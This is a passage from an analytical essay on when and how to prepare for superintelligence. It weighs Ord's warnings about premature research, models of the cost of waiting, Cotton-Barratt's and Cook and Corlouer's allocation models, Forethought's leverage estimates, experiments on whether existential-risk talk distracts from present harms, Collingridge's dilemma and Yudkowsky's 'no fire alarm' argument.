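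This supports Ng only about early technical research. People who had no idea how to control a superintelligence still had plenty to do. They could save money, train in a relevant field or try to work out which problems mattered.

Ord allowed exceptions. Some early research is needed to find out whether the danger is credible and which parts to concentrate on. Some may make the subject respectable, so that many more academics join later. People will also stop donating to a movement that never produces anything concrete. He regarded these as reasons to do a little research for its side effects. Doing research only for that purpose is hard in practice, because academics are unlikely to respect work that the researchers themselves don't expect to be useful.

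### How the advice has aged

When Ord wrote, the median respondent in a survey of 174 experts gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. He concluded from this that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the remaining time has shrunk mainly because twelve years have passed.

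He seems to have been right about nearsightedness. The transformer did not exist until 2017, so someone who spent 2014 looking for flaws in a particular design for an intelligent machine was probably studying something nobody went on to build. More general questions, such as how to specify what people want, have stayed more relevant.

The case for growth is harder to judge because it depends on a date that nobody knows. Someone who followed the advice literally would have spent a decade on growth and turned to specific research in 2024. If AGI arrives in 2030, that leaves six years, too few for a 15-year project that would have finished in 2029 if begun in 2014. If it arrives in 2050, that leaves 26 years, and the decade of growth may have been worthwhile. The same argument can also justify delay every year, because someone can always say that recruiting one more person would do more good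 than starting the work. A movement that keeps accepting this could be very large when the danger arrives and have nothing ready.

There has been little attempt to check whether Ord was right in 2014. Twelve years after the essay came out, a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum featured the copy posted there through the Global Priorities Project and asked readers whether the movement should have done more to build its funding, power, general expertise and size. One reader thought that the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that it had several times drained people and money from efforts that were growing well. Another admitted that their answer rested largely on a belief that people who expect AI soon had too much influence. A few forum comments can't show what would have happened otherwise, but as the second reader noticed, opinions about whether Ord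 was right depend heavily on when people expect AI to arrive.

### What ten years of waiting costs

Suppose superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already, and a precaution takes 15 years to develop and is useless until it is finished. If work starts now, the precaution will be ready in time only if superintelligence does not arrive in the next 15 years, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. If work starts in ten years, the precaution will not be ready for 25 years, and the probability falls to about 0.60.

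Waiting may still be the better choice, because people will know more in ten years. To make up for the lower probability, the finished precaution must be at least 0.74/0.60 times as effective, which is 22% better before rounding. The same calculation works for other figures:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Lead time | Ready in time if work starts now | Ready in time if work starts in 10 years | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
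|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 years | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 2% | 5 years | 0.90 | 0.74 | 22% |
| 2% | 15 years | 0.74 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 2% | 30 years | 0.55 | 0.45 | 22% |
| 5% | 15 years | 0.46 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 10% | 15 years | 0.21 | 0.07 | 187% |

Whether to wait depends heavily on the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving. At 0.1%, roughly what Ng's "hundreds" or "thousands" of years would imply, waiting is justified even if the later work would be only slightly better. At 10%, the later work has to be nearly three times as good to justify waiting.

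The lead time makes no difference to the last column because the yearly chance is constant. A ten-year delay always adds ten more years of the same risk, whether the project takes five years or thirty. This does not refute Russell, whose asteroid arrives on a fixed date. If it will hit in exactly fifty years, a 35-year project can wait ten years and still finish in time, but the same delay would make a 45-year project finish too late to be of any use.

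Most real forecasts lie somewhere between these extremes, and Carla and Omar, the two imaginary forecasters whose dates were averaged earlier, show what can happen. Carla gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 98% chance within 30. Omar gives it 10% and 50%. Suppose they are deciding whether to begin a 15-year project now or in 15 years' time:

| | Carla | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in time if work starts now | 10% | 90% |
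| Ready in time if work starts in 15 years | 2% | 50% |
| Lost by waiting | 8 points | 40 points |

Omar expects AGI much later than Carla does, yet he loses five times as much by waiting. The delay matters only if AGI arrives after the earlier finishing date and before the later one, which Omar thinks is quite likely. Carla thinks the project will probably be too late whenever it starts, so she should look for something she can finish in two years. A distant date can be the reason a project with a long lead time is worth beginning, though people often treat it as a reason to relax. The exception is a date so distant that AGI is very unlikely to arrive before even the delayed project is finished. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has modelled the further problem of how to divide effort between early and late dates.

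### How much better does the work get?

When the danger has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay makes the work a little over 2% more effective. Investment returns alone could provide that gain. At a real return of 3%, a fund grows by 34% in ten years, so a donor who could buy as much useful research per pound in 2036 as in 2026 should invest the money and wait. If the yearly chance is 5%, the donor should spend it now. But if the project has many steps that must be done in sequence, doubling the fund will not halve the time it takes.

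Ord's estimate has a much larger effect. If early research is worth only a tenth as much as later research, waiting makes it ten times as valuable. If that takes ten years, waiting would be better at any yearly chance below about 20%. If it takes 25 years, waiting would still be better at any yearly chance below about 9%. Almost every forecast in this debate would then favor waiting, so it would hardly matter which one was right about the date.

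This conclusion depends heavily on one number, which Ord called "quite plausible" but did not derive. He was also writing about research on specific dangers that lay decades away. The loss from nearsightedness is presumably much smaller for a researcher in 2026 who can experiment on AI systems that people already use. If her work would be only 10% better in ten years, she shouldn't wait at a 2% yearly chance. In this model, people could learn as much about when to start by asking how quickly the work is getting easier as by arguing about dates.

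Two of the model's assumptions could be wrong. The first is that unfinished work is worthless. Half a research programme may be much better than none, which favours starting. The second is that people get wiser while they wait. The Wright brothers learned about wings from their wind-tunnel tests, and might have waited a long time if they had put the tests off until someone understood wings better.

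However, the model keeps the lead time fixed, and better tools could shorten it. If they cut a project from 15 years to five, starting ten years from now would finish it on the same date as starting today. AI that writes software and runs experiments could speed up technical research in this way. It seems less likely to speed up treaty negotiations, because governments take time to trust one another. It may therefore make sense to start on the treaty first, even if the technical problem is harder. Waiting for a clear sign of danger works only if the sign comes at least a full lead time before the danger does.

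### Do distant dangers draw attention from present ones?

Ng had another reason for not worrying about evil AI. In a 2017 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, he complained that people were using the hype about it to whitewash a much more serious problem, job loss. Many others have since made similar objections. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep people from addressing the dangers AI poses to society today. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

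This is Nordmann and Rip's complaint about opportunity costs applied to AI, with the added causal claim that talk of distant dangers reduces what people do about present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, this increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts people from real harms. The paper casts doubt on each step. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment in AI need not mean less concern about its effects. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while calling for self-regulation could distract from current harms.

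Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

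Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second experiment asked instead how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and the third used all three ratings. These were the effects of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines:

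| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, though all of them should be if extinction stories crowded out other worries. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, that decrease fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Only the two increases in the top row and the +0.18 below them were clearly significant after adjustment. So in the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more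 inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because it made AI seem more powerful. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that one frightening headline does not push another out of a reader's mind, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since the participants read five headlines once. Hoes was also cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

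The experiments also can't show what happens to money, researchers or legislators' time. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, also distinguishes public concern from these limited resources. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented social and environmental harms, and it treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

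Whether work on superintelligence takes resources from present problems depends on where those resources come from. If a foundation moves £2 million from studying biased hiring software to studying superintelligence, the critics are right that the work on hiring software has lost that money. If the money comes from a donor who would otherwise have bought a telescope for a university, that work loses no funding. Researchers may be scarcer than money. Ng told a Stanford audience that talent was the scarcest resource in AI. He was talking about companies, but a new grant for superintelligence research could easily draw away people who would otherwise have studied bias.

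Public opinion may matter less to this dispute than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out what persuades people. If they are right, stories about extinction are too weak to draw much public concern away from other issues, and people who want early preparation for superintelligence might win more support by talking about unemployment.

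The strength of the objection also depends on the kind of early work. Ord's researcher, who spends ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter, could have spent them helping someone who was losing a job to a machine, so premature research wastes even more than Ord suggested. But working out which research is premature takes only a few people, and some of what they recommend, such as better ways to check what an AI system will do before a hospital relies on it, would help with both present and distant dangers.

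## Should effort be aimed at early or late arrival?

Someone who decides to start work now still has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. The likeliest date may not be the best choice, because the same effort may achieve far more at another date. The *leverage* of an effort at a given date is how much it would achieve if AI arrived then. The value of preparing for a date is the probability that AI arrives then multiplied by the leverage.

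Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years and an 80% chance that it will arrive later. A year spent preparing for early arrival would lower the risk of disaster by five in 10,000 if AGI came early. A year spent preparing for late arrival would lower it by one in 10,000 if AGI came late. The expected reduction in risk is 0.2 × 5, or 1 in 10,000, for the early work and 0.8 × 1, or 0.8 in 10,000, for the late work. She should therefore prepare for early arrival, even though she thinks it probably won't happen. If the early work would lower the risk by only three in 10,000, its expected reduction would fall to 0.6 in 10,000, and she should prepare for late arrival instead.

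### Why less crowded dates gain

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, worked out where such differences in leverage might come from. He compared safety work for an early case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035), with work for a late case, in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. He left out anything later because work done in 2015 would probably matter less to it.

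He assumed that people have very little idea how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose the solution could take anywhere from ten to a million researcher-years, and the work required is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold steps in that range. Each tenfold increase in total work then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the total work.

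One more researcher-year of work raises the chance of success by about one in 11,500 if the world will do 1,000 researcher-years before AI arrives, and by about one in 115,000 if it will do 10,000. In general, when the chance of success is a constant plus *k* times the logarithm of the total *x*, its slope is *k*/*x*, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total.

Less time means less total work, so each researcher-year counts for more if AI arrives early. Today's work is also likely to be more relevant to AI that arrives soon, because of what Ord called nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt combined these with the probabilities:

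value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ late) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ late) × (total work for late ÷ early)

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussing them first.

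| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work before AI arrives, late ÷ early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done by 2015, late ÷ early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians of the top three rows gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. So an extra unit of direct work was about three times as valuable if it prepared for early arrival rather than late arrival, even though late arrival was four or five times as likely.

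This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which all work comes from earlier work. If someone adds 1% to everything done so far, the total then stays 1% higher for as long as the field keeps growing. Because success rises with the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The length of the wait therefore no longer matters, only how large a share of the existing work one more unit represents. Three times as much past work had gone into the late case, so a unit of work on the early case was a three times larger share. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

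So the same researchers' medians supported aiming at early arrival for someone solving technical problems and at late arrival for someone recruiting. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two extremes. He said that assuming endless growth in attention probably overstated the case for late arrival, and he concluded only that the results "weakly suggest" more work on early arrival.

The estimates varied enough to support almost any conclusion. Combining the lowest figures in the top three rows makes early work worth about an eighth as much as late work, while combining the highest makes it worth 153 times as much. Probably nobody held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for late work.

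Some of the inputs are also out of date. Ord now gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years. If "early" means within those five years, early arrival is about a quarter as likely as late arrival. That ratio is close to the 2015 figure of 0.22, but the early period was then twenty years long. The amount of work already done on each scenario may have changed even more. In 2015 most of it concerned late arrival, whereas safety researchers can now experiment on the systems that companies are selling. If early arrival has since received more work than late arrival, Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about growth favours work on late arrival more strongly than it did in 2015.

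### How fast should a funder spend?

Funders face a similar choice, because money they save can grow but will be useless if AI arrives before they spend it. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering.

In one model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder can spend on research into making AGI safe or on influence over the companies that build AGI, and it invests the rest. The more it spends in a year, the less each additional dollar achieves. Research can go out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

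Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, further preparation helps a great deal, and eventually there is little left to gain. For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives by the probability that it then goes well, and adds up the results with a small discount for other disasters. Cook and Corlouer then searched for the spending plan that made this sum as large as possible. These are approximate average yearly rates for 2022–2030, as shares of the funder's money:

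| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date for AGI 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Actual spending was estimated at between 1% and 3% a year, below even the lowest figure in the table. But the benefit of changing course varied widely. With a problem of medium difficulty and a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan beat a steady 4% a year by 39%. With a hard problem and a median of 2050, the margin was less than 2%.

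In the bottom row, where the problem is hard, the best spending rate is highest if AGI is near and lowest if it is far off. The S-shaped curve seems to explain this. A funder with decades to wait can save until it has enough money to reach the curve's steep part, while one with eight years has to try right away.

If a funder expects AGI soon but success by then looks unlikely, it might save its money in the hope that AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that this was only occasionally the best plan. Saving was best only when the funder could reach steep gains within a few decades, the discount rate was low, and influence either stayed affordable or didn't matter much.

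They also tested a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows the arrival date. If the funder could spend 10% of its money over the last six months, the result was 36% better than with no alarm. Spending 20% over the last year made it 56% better. For example, a 25% chance of success would rise to 34% in the first case and 39% in the second. Surprisingly, the possibility of an alarm was a reason to spend faster beforehand.

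These rates are not suitable as advice for 2026. Cook and Corlouer assumed a budget of $4 billion that was growing by 20% a year, with growth slowing over the next decade. On 24 October 2022, they named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks later. They also admitted that the model dealt poorly with research by other people, which matters more the longer AGI takes.

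Their results can still help test Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns, under which every tenfold increase in money adds the same amount to the chance of success. In their model, raising the budget from 1% to 10% of its actual size lifted the score from 0.044 to 0.092. Raising it to the full budget lifted the score to 0.317, and multiplying the full budget by ten lifted it to 0.668. Each extra dollar still added less as the budget grew, but the average gain per dollar fell only about twofold from the first range to the second and about sixfold from the second to the third, whereas logarithmic returns would have made it fall tenfold each time.

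Replacing the ten in Cotton-Barratt's calculation with two lowers his 3.3 to about 0.7, and replacing it with six lowers it to about 2. This doesn't refute him, because the S-shaped curve is an assumption too, but it shows that his result for direct work depends heavily on how quickly the returns to extra effort fall as a problem gets crowded, which nobody has measured.

### The case for concentrating on the next few years

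An essay in the newsletter Multiplier uses probability and leverage to assess whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It assumes the degree makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their career matters more.

The essay uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. He put 15% of the total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Without the degree, the person can influence decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. With it, they miss the first 15 points but have 1.4 times as much influence over the next 45, which makes 63, so getting the degree is slightly better.

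The essay then assumes that the same work achieves three times as much before 2029 as from 2029 to 2036. Going straight to work is now worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree is still worth 63. The threefold figure comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and the essay accepts that it may be totally wrong. But the two choices would tie if work before 2029 achieved only 1.2 times as much as later work, so a person who thinks that early work has even a modest advantage should probably skip this degree.

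There are several reasons to expect an advantage from aiming effort at early arrival. Few people are preparing for AI that arrives in the next two or three years, whereas if it takes fifteen, governments and many more researchers will probably be working on the problem. Someone preparing for early arrival also knows roughly what to prepare for. The leading companies, their methods and the politicians in charge will probably be much the same in 2028, so a researcher can test ideas on a system that closely resembles the dangerous one. And if the world is less ready for AI that comes early, there is more risk to remove.

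It also seems easier to switch from preparing for early arrival to preparing for late arrival than the reverse. If AI has not arrived by 2030, people who prepared for an early date can turn to longer projects, and they will take their skills and colleagues with them. People who spent those years on a project that finishes in 2040 can't go back and help if AI arrives in 2029.

Early arrival has also become harder to dismiss. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. At 15%, early work needs almost six times the leverage of later work to be equally valuable, but at 30% it needs only a little over twice as much.

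This argument is strong for people who can do something useful immediately and whose alternative is only slightly better, but much weaker for someone with an exceptional long-term opportunity. If the degree in the example made its holder ten times as effective instead of 1.4 times, it would be worth 450 points, and leverage before 2029 would have to be 27 times as high as afterwards to justify skipping it. The argument about switching also assumes that long projects can start late without much loss, but some take many years whenever they begin.

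### Why later dates may have more leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early dates have an advantage for everyone. It compares three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is.

The note distinguishes two ways to improve the future. *Takeover impact* comes from lowering the risk that AI seizes control from humanity. *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if AI does not seize control, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

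The value of preventing a machine takeover depends on how well people prevent coups, and vice versa. Suppose someone lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point. The gain is half a point if humanity, having avoided takeover, would achieve half of its potential, but only a tenth of a point if a dictator would rule forever and humanity would achieve a tenth of it. Likewise, preventing coups achieves nothing if machines take over anyway.

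People who want to prevent takeover should therefore also ask which arrival date would lead to the best future if they succeed. The two authors, whom the note calls Mia and Will, each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities. The full calculation for Mia is:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
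| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect well and manage to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **All four** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |

(The note gives 14% for Mia's 2045 total, but her four figures multiply to 16%.) Will's totals are much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and about 4.2%, mainly because he thinks it far less likely that people with good enough values will have power. Mia and Will both still rate 2035 highest. They think AI that arrives in 2027 is more likely to concentrate power among very few people, because progress would be sudden and institutions would have little time to react. They rate 2045 lower because they think China is more likely to lead by then, and they expect less good to come of a future shaped by an authoritarian government.

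A future that follows arrival in 2035 is worth about 30% more than one that follows arrival in 2027 by Mia's figures, and about 54% more by Will's. So if preparing for 2035 could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point, preparing for 2027 would do more good only if it could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. The threefold advantage in the degree example would pass it easily. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they could build organisations and train people. They might also pay for many AI researchers that were about as capable as humans and still under human control.

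The money and people available could also grow in the meantime. According to the note, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But other people's resources would grow too, and those people might take the best opportunities.

For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, the note tentatively recommends aiming at arrival in 2045, because the risk of takeover is expected to be lower by then and their work is therefore less likely to go to waste. It is unclear whether they could improve the future more in that case. They would know more but probably have less influence, since many people who worry about AI are now closely connected to the leading companies and would lose that advantage if AI development moved to a government or to China.

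Forethought calls this a rough research note and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Before making the estimates, the researchers had expected the future to be better the later AI arrived. Their method also treats each project as either preventing takeover or improving what follows, although many projects do both. The estimates are therefore too unreliable to use for choosing a date. The distinction between how much risk people can remove and how good the future they save would be is more useful, because someone who says that early arrival has the most leverage may have considered only the risk.

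The choice between projects depends on how likely each arrival date is as well as on leverage, so the note's conclusions about leverage are not in themselves advice about what to do. A project aimed at 2045 could have three times the leverage of one aimed at 2035 and still be a worse choice for someone who thinks arrival in 2035 is four times as likely.

### Planning for more than one date

Toby Ord thinks people should stop looking for a single date to plan around. In his Forethought essay, the mayor of a town beside a volcano learns of a 20% chance that it will erupt next year. She can't carry on as though it won't erupt just because experts find that outcome credible too. Ord worries that government ministers will treat uncertainty about AI this way and choose whichever date suits them.

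*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, develops the example of a town threatened by a volcano. Some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But it should start on the earthworks too, because if the volcano stays quiet for a decade, the town will have had time to build them.

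Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, he decided there was not enough time for another book to have an effect. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to be written, published and widely read, and he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

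The 80% figure applies if the book has its whole effect as soon as the five years are over. If its influence were instead spread evenly over the following ten years, more of it would come too late, and the book would keep about 60% of its value on Ord's forecast. The loss would be larger on Kokotajlo's forecast. His median for AI that matches top experts is 2030, so the book would lose more than half its value even if it had its whole effect right after the five years.

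Even losing half of an option's value may not change the decision, since, as Ord points out, a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first. He accepts that other things matter too, since work that pays off now may also be more neglected.

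Toby Ord's examples of slow projects are encouraging, but he chose ones that succeeded. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. Many other organisations and research fields that started in the same years must have failed, and a person choosing a long project should allow for the risk of failure as well as for AI arriving early.

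Someone who prepares for a late date should also expect a different world. There were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote, and in another nine years today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may lead in making chips, and mass unemployment may have made limits on AI popular. He therefore recommends caution about plans that depend on who is in power now. He also warns against statements that would discredit the people who made them if AI took another twenty years, a danger Cotton-Barratt had raised in 2015.

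### Dividing the work between people

A group can prepare for several arrival dates even if each person in it prepares for only one. In the town by the volcano, the bus company can plan the evacuation while the engineers build the earthworks. If everyone spent half the week on each, both jobs would be done less well. Ord recommends the same for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the Wiblin interview. Governments and people who work on AI safety should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, and individuals should specialise. A researcher who already works at a leading AI company should probably prepare for early arrival, while a student who might have a senior government job in fifteen years shouldn't give up that path just because AI might come first.

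Cotton-Barratt's model also supports a mixture, even though his result for direct work favors the early case. His ratio of 3.3 compares the value of one more unit of work on the early case with one more on the late case, assuming late arrival will get ten times as much work in total. As people move to the early case, it becomes more crowded and its advantage shrinks. With his other medians, the advantage disappears once late arrival gets only three times as much work, because 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 is about 1. At that point, the next person should be indifferent between the two.

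So the right choice for one person depends on what everyone else is doing, and people disagree about what that is. Ord thinks that governments and the public give far too little attention to early arrival. Among people who already work on AI safety, he sees many more appeals for short-term projects than for long-term ones, and suspects that they may be neglecting late arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. The essay in Multiplier that argues for early work estimates that the field's present division of effort is already fairly close to the one it recommends.

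Fear of regret can also distort how people divide effort between early and late arrival. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people would avoid preparing for early arrival because they would look foolish if they spent twenty years on a danger that never came. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived just before they finished. Both fears concern how a decision will look afterwards. An engineer who spends three years on earthworks before the volcano erupts will regret it, but the town was still right to start building them, as long as someone else was planning the evacuation.

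## Will there be a clear warning in time to act?

If the ground always shook for a month before an eruption, the town by the volcano would still have to build the earthworks in advance, but nobody would need to leave home until the shaking started. If superintelligence also came with a reliable warning, governments could put off their most expensive precautions until the warning appeared.

The best argument for waiting is that a clear warning may come in time to act. People learn more about a danger as it gets closer, and a precaution tied to a warning sign costs little if the sign never appears. Suppose AI will become dangerous enough in twenty years to justify a limit on the size of AI systems, and the limit would cost a country $50 billion a year in lost growth. Imposing it now would cost $1 trillion by then. If a sign appeared two years before the danger, the country could impose the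 limit then and be just as safe for $100 billion. Donors would benefit from a warning too, since six months' notice raised a funder's chance of success by about a third in Cook and Corlouer's model.

Oren Etzioni, who thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, has suggested watching for warning signs he calls "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries collapsing and AGI arriving. It adds that human-level AI would be too late a warning if superintelligence followed soon afterwards. Miners could leave within minutes of seeing a canary fall, but if preparing for superintelligence takes much longer, the warning would have to come much earlier.

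### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence can also mean losing the chance to use it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in 1980. People can still control a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

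When cars were rare, for example, a city could have kept them out of its centre with a single law, but nobody knew what the exhaust from millions of them would do to the air. By the time people knew, they had built their homes, shops and jobs around driving.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a related problem with fish stocks. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take each year without destroying the stock, and political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates. Fleets therefore take too many, even where laws exist to prevent it. A warning about AI would probably meet the same pressure, because companies that have invested billions have a strong incentive to prefer the most reassuring interpretation.

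The dilemma is less hopeless than it sounds. Commercial nuclear reactors, which Collingridge thought showed it most strongly, have killed far fewer people than many expected. According to the UCLA article, the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause roughly 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article attributes nuclear power's good record to several layers of backup systems, a small number of sites with competent operators, and wide agreement that reactors needed strict control.

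AI has some of these advantages. Only a few companies train the most powerful systems, so governments could in principle monitor them as they monitor reactors. But after release, the systems spread to millions of users, and the article lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the risks that people manage worst. Regulators of reactors and aircraft have also learned from accidents. The article acknowledges that catching up late counts as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no one alive to learn from the accident.

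Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling also list keeping several options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. For example, a tax office that hands its assessments to AI could keep enough trained staff to take them back. The office could then wait for evidence without losing control, but it would have to pay the staff for years before there was any sign that it needed them.

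### The smoke-filled room

Even if a sign appears in time, people may not act on it. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested what people do when a room fills with smoke. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened.

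Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10%. In five of eight groups of three students with no actors, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was making them cough.

If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

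Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment and these figures from it in his influential essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to appear calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw two other people who appeared calm.

Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone hears the bell and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. People who hesitate over smoke coming under a door will walk out when the bell rings, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire because most alarms are false. If they were hesitating only because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more over the bell.

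### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky thought that every sign of AGI would be open to argument, so there would never be a moment when everyone agreed it was time to act and felt safe saying so.

A milestone may not give a clear warning because it can reveal more about the task than about the machine, as a computer's victory at chess did in 1997. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's later victory at Go more seriously because the program's methods were more general. But he admitted that anyone could argue that Go had also turned out to be easier than it looked.

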